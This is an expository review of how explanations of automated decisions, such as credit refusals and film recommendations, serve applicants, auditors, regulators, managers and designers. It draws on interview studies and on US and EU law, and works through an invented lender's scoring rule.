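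However, an explanation's popularity is a weak guide to whether it helped. About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by naming a feature they already thought important or irrelevant. In the loan scenario they often named employment and income, and one wrote, "income matters." People may therefore prefer an explanation that confirms what they already believe. An applicant to the invented lender might accept income as the obvious reason and never ask about the points given for years at an address. The survey, conducted in 2022, also asked participants to imagine a refusal, and it did not test whether they understood the explanations they liked.

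### What legal experts could do with them

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether explanations of this kind would let a bank's customers use their rights under the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty experts and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts answered the questionnaire as if they were the bank's legal adviser. In the scenario, a model trained on German credit data had refused credit to two customers, only one of whom was a high risk.

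For each customer, every expert saw a chart of feature importance for the whole model. They also saw two of three local explanations: feature importance for that customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and the other to approval.

| Explanation | Good enough for contesting the decision? | Good enough for checking that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|
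| Feature importance, whole model | No | No |
| Feature importance, one customer | Evenly split | Strongly no |
| Counterfactuals | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Pair of rules | Split between no and unsure | Opinions varied |

Only six experts judged the counterfactuals and only four the rules, so a small majority here is one or two people. Their comments are more informative than the tallies. One thought that the table of counterfactuals, which also showed the customer's own details, would let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another expected customers to like learning from it how to improve their chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. An expert commenting on feature importance for one customer said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". That is true if contesting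 only means asking someone to look again, but the customer would have little to say in support of the request.

The experts gave almost the same answers whether the refusal was correct or mistaken. This is understandable because these explanations all describe how the model reached its prediction, and a model can reach a wrong prediction in the same way as a right one. Customers therefore need evidence from outside the model to show that they would have repaid.

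### What people would want to check

A customer who wants to judge whether a system is fair must first decide which features to worry about. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise as potential decision subjects and analysed the answers of 26. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants explored a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. They chose which features the model should not discriminate on, picked a fairness measure for each, and set the largest deviation they would tolerate.

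Participants chose six features on average. Gender and being a foreign worker each got 21 votes, and age got 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which no discrimination law protects. "I think that's just nonsense," one participant said of its use. AI specialists who work with the same data often check only gender, age and foreign-worker status, so a fairness report written to their standards would not have covered telephone numbers. For the most popular pairings of a feature with a standard measure, participants also tolerated smaller average deviations, about 3 to 6 percent, than the 10 or 20 percent that specialists often allow.

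The measure they chose most often was *counterfactual fairness*, which here meant changing one feature, holding the rest fixed, and checking that the result stays the same. This suits someone who suspects discrimination and wants to know that certain changes would not affect the result. A refused applicant who plans to reapply wants to know which changes would.

The invented model has no input for gender, so it would pass the test automatically even if women in the lender's area moved house more often than men and lost points under the address rule. Comparing approval rates for women and men could reveal this, but none of the 26 participants chose the standard measure that makes this comparison.

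Luo and colleagues excluded from their main results four participants who thought fairness meant judging everyone by their ability to repay. Those four chose features such as the size of the loan, which none of the remaining 26 selected. So some applicants would want assurance that the lender did consider a feature. Luo and colleagues also asked about fairness in general and never gave participants a decision about themselves, so the study shows what people might want to check but not what they would need in order to check it.

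### What the law gives a refused applicant

US law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, whatever method they use to decide. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Failing to reach the required score does not count as a specific reason. But the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

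The commentary allows more than one way of finding the principal reasons in a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For the refused applicant, the first comparison gives income and years at the address. The second could give debt ratio and years at the address, if people who only just pass tend to have low debts and incomes close to the applicant's. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore lawfully send either of two letters. Neither would have to include a number to aim for, so the notice helps the applicant understand the refusal more than it helps them succeed on a second attempt.

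Under a separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the GDPR has since 2018 entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to rate her as a poor risk. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, reports that she wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and, if necessary, correct it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal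 weighting", which did not enable her to do either.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the minimum that the agency should disclose. For the invented lender, the list would include the three recorded inputs, the formula, the points for each input (160, −70 and 40), and any ranges within which applicants get the same points. The expert also wanted scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the explanation she received.

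The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people can require a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a passage quoted by the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. A formula alone is not enough, since few people could follow it. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. State and colleagues' experts thought this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, was barely adequate for contesting a decision and inadequate for checking its lawfulness. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

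An Austrian court found in this customer's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled. A clear letter would help someone who needs a phone contract or a loan this year much more than a right that takes so long to enforce. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

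Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The listed uses include credit assessment and, unlike the GDPR's provision, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help a loan applicant even when a loan officer made the final decision.

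It is unclear when people can start using this right. *Article 113* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use the right yet. The amendment also postponed the duty, described by Hummel and colleagues, to inform people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them. Even if the right already applies, applicants may therefore not know that they have a reason to use it.

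| Law | What a refused applicant gets | Purpose it serves best | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons, or a way to get them | Understanding | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to their data, if the decision was fully automated | Understanding, as a step towards contesting | In force; amendments proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understanding | Applies on paper since August 2026; practical effect doubtful until December 2027 |

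### An income 3,000 higher

Another applicant to the invented lender earns 47,000, has a debt ratio of 30 percent and has lived at the same address for four years. The applicant's score is 300 + 188 − 60 + 40 = 468, and the lender refuses the loan. An income 3,000 higher would have added the missing 12 points, so the lender could truthfully write: "Had your income been 3,000 higher, we would have approved your loan."

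Suppose this applicant lives in a district that lenders redlined for decades. Few families there could get a mortgage, so more of today's residents rent, and tenants move more often than owners. It is then equally true that this applicant would have scored 488 and got the loan if the lender had given everyone the 60 points that an average applicant earns for time at an address.

Both statements are counterfactuals that follow from the same formula. The one about income makes the shortfall the applicant's problem to solve, while the one about the rule makes it the lender's. Explanation software almost always produces the first kind because it searches for changes to the applicant's data while holding the model fixed.

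Suresh and colleagues want explanations of loan decisions to cover redlining and also the difficulty that people with criminal records have in finding work. That difficulty lowers their income, but an income figure doesn't show why it is low. An applicant told only to earn more may conclude that they have not tried hard enough.

A lender could fairly reply that it did not draw the old boundaries, and that nobody can tell whether redlining explains this applicant's four years. Explaining the history would not help the applicant buy a house, either. Someone who expects a raise in the spring can use the 3,000 figure at once, whereas a campaign against the address rule might take years and fail. The preference for counterfactuals in Ahn and colleagues' loan scenario suggests that many people would want the figure.

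The lender can both give the applicant the income figure and disclose the address rule, with evidence of whether the rule predicts repayment. The lender has no good reason to keep the rule if it predicts little. If it predicts a lot, the lender can defend using it, but should still expect people to ask whether it passes on the effects of earlier discrimination.

### When applicants use the advice to game the model

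Lenders also worry that applicants will follow such advice in ways that change the data without making repayment more likely. The first invented applicant needs a debt ratio of 10 percent instead of 35. Paying off the debt would probably make them a safer borrower. Moving it to a relative's credit card and promising to pay the relative back would produce the same score, but the applicant would still owe just as much. Similarly, someone could give the address of the parent they grew up with and claim to have lived there for twenty years.

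If enough applicants falsely claimed a long stay at one address, the claim would no longer predict repayment, and the next version of the model would give fewer points for it. Applicants who really had stayed would lose points because others had lied, so honest applicants also have an interest in preventing gaming.

The risk differs between features, so it is a poor reason to withhold everything. A lender can check income against tax records or payslips, so it risks little by telling people that more income would help. It has more reason to be cautious about features that people can change easily. One of State and colleagues' experts noticed a chart that seemed to show that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve a customer's chances, and suspected that the chart was misleading. If the chart had been accurate, it would have revealed a weakness in the model, because moving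 money between accounts doesn't make a customer any richer.

Secrecy also protects a lender less than it might seem, because brokers who handle hundreds of applications can work out roughly what a model rewards and sell that knowledge. A person who applies once has only the letter. In State and colleagues' questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict between giving these explanations and the bank's interests. Opinions were more divided in the interviews, where one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

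### Recommendations and the person who receives them

In Tomsett and colleagues' terms, a person who uses a film service is an operator when searching for something to watch, an executor when choosing from the suggestions, a decision subject when spending the evening on the choice, and a data subject when the record they leave helps train the next version of the system. Viewers may want explanations for four purposes that parallel the loan applicant's: to learn why the service suggested a film, to get better suggestions, to correct a false picture of their tastes, or to object that the service is promoting its own productions.

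A refusal letter arrives after the lender has decided, but an explanation of a recommendation appears while the viewer is still deciding. The explanation can therefore influence the viewer's choice, and the company usually gains if the viewer accepts the recommendation.

In a 2007 survey of research on explanations in recommender systems, Tintarev and Masthoff identified seven aims for such explanations. The examples in the table are about a slow, three-hour courtroom drama.

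| Aim | What it means | Explanation that might serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system chose the item | "You watched two legal thrillers last week" |
| Scrutability | Let people tell the system it is wrong | The same, with a button to remove either thriller |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | "We are unsure about this one" |
| Effectiveness | Help people choose well | "Three hours long, with little action" |
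| Persuasiveness | Get people to try the item | "Nine out of ten viewers like you loved it" |
| Efficiency | Help people choose quickly | "Like your favourite, but slower" |
| Satisfaction | Make the service pleasant to use | Any of these, if short and friendly |

Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict whenever the film is wrong for the viewer. The remark about little action would put off people who want a thriller, which helps them but reduces the number of films started. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney tested this conflict by asking people to rate a book after seeing only an explanation of why the system had recommended it, and again after learning more about the book. When the explanation showed how similar readers had rated the book, people tended to rate it too highly at first, so this kind of explanation sells books but also leaves readers disappointed.

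Satisfaction can conflict with effectiveness too. In 2012, Tintarev and Masthoff published experiments with films and cameras in which they adapted explanations to the features each person cared about. They expected this to help people choose, but it made the explanations less effective, even though people may have liked them more. Balog and Radlinski measured all seven aims in 2020 and found that they were not independent. A company can therefore score well on several aims in a questionnaire without showing that anyone chose a better film. Bilgic and Mooney's comparison of ratings before and after is a stricter test.

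Ahn and colleagues' survey included two film scenarios, one with a welcome recommendation and the other with an unwelcome one. To explain their rankings, participants cited browsing history 53 times and genre 16 times. One wrote that the use of browsing history "made the most sense". People can recognise their own history, which may be why they find it convincing. But if a service recommended a film partly because it had paid for it, viewers would like an explanation that mentioned only their history, even though it would be incomplete.

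### What platforms must disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act entitles people who receive recommendations to less explanation than the GDPR gives someone refused credit by a computer. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and any options users have to change them. The duty has applied to most platforms since February 2024, though small companies are exempt. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.

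This is a global explanation, so platforms can comply without explaining any individual suggestion. The Act is stricter about advertising and requires platforms to let people see the main reasons they were shown each advert. The Act covers only platforms that distribute what their users provide, such as videos or goods for sale, so a subscription service that shows only films it has licensed probably falls outside its scope.

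Suppose a video platform keeps recommending cartoons to a parent because a child once borrowed the account. The parent reads in the platform's terms that recommendations depend mainly on viewing history, which correctly explains the cartoons. But to stop the cartoons, the parent needs to see which videos are in that history and be able to delete them. As a data subject, the parent can request a copy of the history under the GDPR. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to describe any controls it offers over its recommendations, but it does not require the platform to offer one that would remove the cartoons.

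## People who audit, manage, design and build systems

A company usually explains a system to its own staff before it tells applicants or viewers anything, and often it explains the system to no one else. The main evidence comes from two sets of interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. In one, about twenty data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools described what they would want from such tools. In the other, about thirty people from some twenty organisations described how their organisations used explanations and who received them.

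### Who received explanations

The table lists the eight deployments that the researchers selected for publication.

| What the model does | Explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assesses insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Finds malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Helps to distribute cash | Feature importance | Engineers |
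| Detects smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judges the sentiment of posts | Feature importance | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Helps with access to Medicare | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Detects objects in images | Smallest change that makes the model misjudge an image | Quality-assurance engineers |

None of the eight served the people the models made predictions about. In the loan deployment, the explanations did not go directly to borrowers. Data scientists trained the model, and risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values before launch to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Once the model was running, loan officers could see the explanations, and customer-support staff could use them to answer borrowers' questions about decisions. Borrowers therefore heard only what an employee chose to tell them. The company that produced the explanations hoped to show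 them to borrowers eventually.

Many organisations did not trust their explanations enough to share them externally. They judged the explanations against the views of experts in the field, and the two often differed because the models had picked up coincidental patterns. One company that analyses videos of drivers trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. People raise their cheeks when they smile, and it turned out that the cheek model relied on the mouth. An engineer can use that discovery to improve the model, but it would only confuse the driver.

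Some obstacles were technical. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced the price of their policies, but the calculation took too long. When it did finish, the results were mostly a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price. Organisations also struggled to produce counterfactuals that people could act on, and some worried about exposing private data.

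Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, suggests that engineers may lack incentives to share what they learn about a model's faults. At a workshop described by Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, a participant from a financial institution said that data scientists look after their careers and will study explanation methods only when they have to or when they expect someone to raise the subject. If so, applicants' legal rights may do more than faster software to get organisations to share explanations with outsiders.

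The deployment interviews may overstate the engineers' share. About half of the people who described deployments were research scientists or engineers, and about a third were executives. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies. A loan officer might have described the same deployments differently.

### Has this changed since 2020?

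The best recent evidence comes from news organisations. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine of them, including the BBC and the LA Times. Seven of the nine personalised what readers saw. None reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one product employee guessed that the engineers at their organisation "probably use everything".

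Three organisations had built dashboards that showed editors how the recommender behaved. The dashboards revealed some mistakes that accuracy scores would not have shown. At one organisation, the recommender had linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected that not every story about Jewish people should lead to the Holocaust. Engineers elsewhere mostly debugged by hand, for instance by checking what the model recommended to a few chosen users.

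Readers got much less explanation. One organisation already used general labels such as "based in the area", and several were open to doing more. But an engineer at another recalled that only one person, a student, had got in touch in the first year after the recommender's launch. The engineer took this as a sign that few people cared, but it is weak evidence, because readers who do not know that software chose their articles have no reason to write in about it.

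News recommendations matter less to a reader than a loan does to an applicant, so these interviews cannot show what banks do now. But they suggest that the old pattern persists where no law or customer demands a change. The old doubts about the quality of explanations also remain. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) said that one of their main difficulties was judging whether an explanation is any good.

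### How engineers find faults

An engineer at the invented lender might hear that the model keeps refusing people who would have repaid. The data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' first set of interviews described problems like this. They wanted to know which cases a model handled badly and which features they could drop, and one wondered whether 5 features would work as well as 60. They also wanted a warning when new cases began to differ from the training data, especially in a feature that strongly affected the model's predictions.

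The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed wrote test cases with the help of doctors or business analysts, then looked for cases where the model behaved strangely. They spent much of their time comparing versions of a model and had few tools for this. One data scientist in finance found that LIME, a popular method of estimating feature importance, gave very different results each time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among the causes of bad explanations. An engineer can detect it by running the method many times, but an applicant who gets one letter with one set of reasons has no way to check for it.

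Some faults came from outside the model. One practitioner described trying to work out whether the model or the software around it had caused a problem, after a colleague had suggested reusing the parameters from last time. An engineer with that problem needs to know what happened to the data on its way into and out of the model, which a feature-importance chart will not show.

### Two approval rates

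Auditors often ask questions that no individual case can answer. Suppose the invented lender receives 300 applications from two ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 100 |
| Approved | 120 | 42 |
| Refused | 80 | 58 |
| Approval rate | 60 percent | 42 percent |

Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. US lenders call this the *adverse impact ratio*, and a ratio of 1 means both groups had the same approval rate. If everyone had the same underlying chance of approval, luck would produce a gap this wide only about three times in a thousand, so an auditor would want to find the cause.

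Even someone who collected all 138 refusal letters could not calculate the ratio without knowing how many people the lender had approved and which group each applicant belonged to.

The lender may not know which group each person belongs to either. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. They report that lenders generally don't have data on borrowers' race, except for mortgages, where applicants may choose to disclose it. Lenders instead estimate race from people's surnames and where they live, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, described in a 2014 paper. An auditor's ratio may therefore depend on guesses about individuals' race that would not belong in a letter to an applicant.

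A ratio of 0.70 does not prove that the lender broke the law. US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, deciding based on a characteristic such as race, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group without a sufficient business reason. Under a 1978 guideline for US employers, a ratio below 0.8 was a warning sign, but the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that regulators had given lenders no definite test or threshold.

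Lenders have filled this gap in different ways. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If people in group B had defaulted more often and the model did not widen the difference, the institution would consider the model low-risk. Another lender might respond to the same 300 decisions by searching for a fairer model.

### Looking for a fairer model

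The usual way to search is to remove one feature, retrain the model and measure the gap again. Suppose that without years at address, the invented lender would approve 116 people in group A and 51 in group B. The approval rates become 58 and 51 percent, and their ratio rises to 0.88. The lender has found a possible *less discriminatory alternative*, provided the new model predicts repayment about as well as the old one.

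People disagree about how close "about as well" has to be. Some lenders measure a model by its *KS*, which shows how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. If 70 percent of defaulters but only 20 percent of repayers score below some cut-off, and no other cut-off separates them better, the KS is 0.50. Suppose the invented lender's old model has a KS of 0.50 and the new one has 0.49, which is 2 percent lower. One of Black and colleagues' participants knew modellers who would reject the new model because they would accept nothing below the original figure. The participant thought this unfair, since firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it.

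Most participants described removing one feature at a time as their main method, but this works poorly on complicated models because the remaining features can often stand in for the missing one. A few described more thorough searches, in which a firm builds thousands of candidate models and picks the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. An auditor who reads that a lender "searched for alternatives and found none" therefore needs to know how it searched.

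### Internal validators, regulators and outside investigators

Auditors have very different levels of access to the systems they audit. The table is based mainly on the fair-lending interviews and the US laws that Black and colleagues describe.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validator | The model, its inputs and test results, often with estimates of race | Whether each input is lawful and sensible, whether the model is stable, and whether groups fare differently |
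| Regulator | What the lender documents or reveals during an examination | Proof that the lender tested the model, and its reasons for keeping it |
| Outside investigator | Published data, and anything a company or court releases | Patterns of harm, and enough access to find their cause |

An internal validator works for the lender but usually not for the team that built the model. Bhatt and colleagues found that regulation required financial firms to review their models internally, and that the firms' data scientists hoped to use explanations in these reviews. One check is to change an input slightly and see how much the score changes. If one extra pound of income moved an applicant's score by 50 points, the validator would suspect that the model was unstable.

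Much of the work can happen before there is a model to explain. In Hong and colleagues' interviews, some builders and auditors wrote a "model white paper" together at the start of a project, stating what each feature meant, how the team calculated it, and why using it would not break the law. According to a participant in the fair-lending study, some lenders also sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Red inputs are forbidden, and yellow ones need more analysis. A validator at the invented lender might put income on the green list and years at address on the yellow one, because of its effect on people who move often.

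Validators at many lenders do not share their results with the people who build the models, because lenders fear that modellers with access to data on race might build it into a model, which would be *disparate treatment*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) assigns explanations of model errors to the engineers who deploy a system, so that they can debug it. But an engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues described modellers whose model had failed a test for disparate impact. They could not see the analysis, and they did not know how to change the model when their colleagues told them to.

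Some lenders have started to relax this separation. At one, modellers can use an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they may run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might infer the hidden data. The same worry applies to explanations given to applicants, since a person who can query a model without limit can learn much more than from any single answer.

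A regulator mostly examines how the lender justified its choices. US financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and participants said these examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits. If a lender wants to launch a model that has a disparate impact, staff often write a memo for the regulator. One participant said the memo would describe the model, list its variables, report its performance and test results, and state whether the lender found fairer alternatives and why it adopted or rejected them. In its memo, the invented lender would have to report the ratio of 0.70 and explain why it turned down the model that achieved 0.88.

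Such memos can become an end in themselves. One engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model, which is easier than finding one. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests when a model used only ordinary credit data, partly because nobody there was sure what they would change based on the results. A regulator who reads a polished justification therefore still has to ask what the lender would have done if the test results had been different.

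Some lenders may soon drop the internal checks that the study describes. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B. Courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact, so lenders may still face claims, but they have less reason to expect questions from that regulator.

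Outside investigators, such as journalists and academic researchers, have the least access. US law requires lenders to publish data on individual mortgages. An investigator could use this data to calculate approval rates for different groups and find a ratio of 0.70, but still not learn about the address rule. Regulators may know about the rule, but they keep their examinations confidential. Black and colleagues point out that this secrecy helps lenders speak candidly but also stops researchers and advocates from seeing what happens. Their interviews did not focus on outside investigators, so we can mostly only infer what investigators would ask for if they had better access.

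### Four people with two positions

Black and colleagues labelled each of their 35 participants as an engineer, lawyer, regulator or third party, by the role that fitted best. Their table gives two professional backgrounds for four of them. Two were regulators and engineers, one was a regulator and a third party, and one was a third party and a lawyer. They may have held these roles at different times, since the table lists backgrounds and the text calls one of the four a former regulator.

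The labels affect how to read the quotations. The "engineer" who described firms putting on a credible performance for regulators also had a background as a regulator. Someone who has both helped write documents for regulators and reviewed them may be more likely to recognise a performance than an engineer who has only helped write them. A reader who sorted the quotations by label would count this remark as an engineer's complaint about auditors, but it could equally be an auditor's complaint about lenders.

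### Managers who decide what to launch

Fair-lending staff can recommend a less discriminatory model, but the business side usually decides whether to use it. One engineer explained that an executive may reject the advice as too costly and accept the legal risk. To make this decision, a manager at the invented lender would need to compare the two models on their ratios (0.70 and 0.88) and KS scores, and preferably see a forecast of the money at stake. Some lenders in the study converted performance into dollars. A chart explaining one applicant's score would help little with this decision.

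People do not always base these decisions on numbers alone. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing. Like a KS score, this question does not explain the model, but it may better explain the decision.

Only two of Hong and colleagues' 22 participants were product managers, so the study mostly reports what data scientists think managers want. In their accounts, product managers set the requirements for a model and check that it meets them. Managers and clients also wanted to learn about the business. One consultant found that the most important features in a model tend to be obvious, while the fifth or sixth may be something new that the company can influence. A social media company that built a model to predict which users would return mainly wanted to learn what brought them back, and cared less about the model's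 accuracy.

An employee may also need an explanation to defend a decision to a manager. One participant had built a model to detect faults in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money, so the engineer who stops it has to tell a manager why, and the model's prediction alone is a poor reason. If the model also identifies a likely cause, the engineer can justify the stoppage and perhaps prevent another.

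Explanations also helped data scientists win trust within their companies. One who worked in finance spent years giving compliance staff plots and other information to take to their superiors, and eventually gained more freedom to choose which kinds of model to use. That is a good outcome if the plots showed that the models were sound, but some participants suggested that including an explanation was reassuring whatever it contained. A manager who approves a launch because an explanation is attached has learned very little about the model. Another participant warned that people in a company can build on one another's confidence until nobody checks the underlying assumptions.

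### Managers who answer customers

Explanations also help companies deal with customers after a system is launched. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted them for responding to complaints. At banks in Hong and colleagues' study, sales staff were sometimes more curious than the customer about why a loan was refused, because they wanted to grant more loans. They looked for explanations that showed how to turn a refusal into an approval.

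A sales representative at the hypothetical lender who sees that an applicant is 50 points short might help by suggesting that they pay off a debt. But the representative might also coach applicants to game the model, as a broker could.

Managers can also choose which true explanation to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. The bank does not mention that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are correct, but only the second would give her grounds for a complaint. Someone who checks the bank's letters for accuracy would find nothing wrong, so an auditor has to ask which explanations the bank generated but did not send.

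The five product staff whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed were often more open with coworkers than with the public. One described showing editors which features mattered to the model and why an article had done worse than they expected, for instance because it had not attracted young readers. Another thought that newsrooms might fear complaints if they explained their lists to readers, and saw no reason to "poke the bear". A third worried about overloading readers with an explanation for every article. The fear of complaints is about the organisation's needs and the worry about overload is about readers' needs, but both lead to articles appearing without an explanation.

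### Designers have to understand what they explain

In many companies, a designer who may have no training in machine learning turns a model's numbers into a sentence, a chart or a button. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, most of whom worked on different products. About two-thirds of the products included some description of their data or algorithm, but only 37.5 percent included explanations of individual decisions.

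A designer needs to understand a system well enough to know which sentences about it are true. Suppose a designer at the invented lender receives the refused applicant's three contributions, and income's is the largest. The sentence "Your income was the main reason for our decision" would be true only in comparison with the average applicant. When the applicant is compared with the other group described earlier, income contributed least. The designer therefore has to ask the engineers which comparison they used and state it in the letter.

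The designer might instead write, "Earn 12,500 more and we will approve your loan." This leaves out the conditions on the advice, such as staying at the same address. An engineer may never mention them because they seem obvious, and an applicant would not know to ask. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study called this problem the "curse of knowledge", meaning that people who build models struggle to tell what others do not know. Designers therefore need to know what the model predicted, how the explanation method works, and when its results stop being true.

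They also need to know what the recipient will do next. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. The user could do nothing about a delay caused by bad weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. An explanation that gave the weight of each feature without showing whether the user could act would not have served the tool's purpose.

Another designer worked on a system that searches medical literature to help doctors choose treatments. Doctors disliked explanations of the system's reasoning, so the designer showed them what they would have looked for themselves: a relevant paper, how well it matched their patient, and its findings on the treatment. This format suited the system because its evidence came from papers. If a model reached its recommendation in some other way, the same format might lead doctors to trust it for reasons unrelated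 to how it worked.

Many of the IBM designers found it hard to reconcile what users wanted with what the algorithms could provide. They lacked some of the technical knowledge needed to discuss the options with data scientists, and product teams were reluctant to spend time on explanations before a release. The designers asked for guidance on what to explain and examples of interfaces that did it well. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a design process based on users' questions.

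Designers who understood a system still could not explain it however they liked. One who worked with doctors said that they cared most about avoiding interruptions, and that every added explanation interrupted their work. Another worried that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent" if it showed users odd cases that put them off. Companies also wanted to protect their data and avoid legal trouble.

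These interviews report what designers at one company believe about users. The designers chose products whose users they knew well, so their accounts are more reliable than those of engineers who have never met a user, but they could still be wrong about what a doctor needs. They have more direct knowledge of the constraints on their own work. For example, a designer at the invented lender could understand the address rule and still have to leave it out of the letter because the company's lawyers do not want to defend it.

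## Whether a person's role settles what they need explained

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a general assumption that the role a person plays "can determine their explainability needs". A designer who drafts a lender's refusal letter, for example, rarely meets the people who will receive it, and has to guess what they need explained from the fact that they applied and were refused. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which presents a system for adapting explanations to their audience, similarly assumes that in hospitals clinicians need to inspect feature contributions and patients need accessible wording that does not alarm them.

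### Four premises

Researchers rarely spell out why a role should determine a need. Four premises would be enough:

1. Each person has one role, which other people can identify and which stays the same.
2. People in the same role know similar things.
3. People in the same role want explanations for the same purpose.
4. A person's knowledge and purpose settle which explanation will serve them.

If these are all true, and small differences in knowledge don't matter, then a person's role settles which explanation they need. A lender could prepare one letter for applicants, one screen for loan officers and one report for auditors without asking any of them what they need.

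If people in the same role have different purposes, they might still happen to need the same explanation, but the designer would no longer have a reason to expect this.

A person's role could settle what they need explained even if people in another role need the same explanation. Auditors and applicants might both need to know the address rule, for example. Evidence that people in different roles share needs therefore counts against a different claim, that every role needs its own explanation. The most relevant evidence here is about people in the same role who need different things.

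### People with several roles

Hoffman and colleagues set out to record what different stakeholders need and came to doubt that they fall into distinct groups. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel, government scientists and consultants. They began each interview by discussing which "hat" or "hats" the person was comfortable representing. The planned questions included whether the person relied on an AI system at work, how it had been explained to them, and when more knowledge would have helped.

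Hoffman and colleagues write that all but two participants had experience in more than one role, but they write elsewhere that every participant has at least two roles. The first statement covers whole careers, so it does not show that participants held those roles at the same time. Four participants described themselves as end users although their main job was something else. The researchers therefore had to consider which role each participant was speaking from in each comment.

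The first premise can be defended if people hold only one role at a time, but some hold two at once. A loan officer who applies for a mortgage alternates between roles, and the lender can tell which one they are in from how they log in. But one participant described using a tool to get an answer and then having to justify that answer to a commander. This person needed enough information to use the tool and enough to explain the answer to somebody else, and knowing that they were a "user" would have revealed only the first need.

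### Shared needs, and people who did not want to know

The interviews also suggested that people in different roles could share needs. Legal and contracting professionals, for example, may need similar explanations. End users and policy analysts may both need to understand *edge cases*, the unusual situations in which a system is likely to fail. A lender could therefore give loan officers and auditors the same account of where its model fails.

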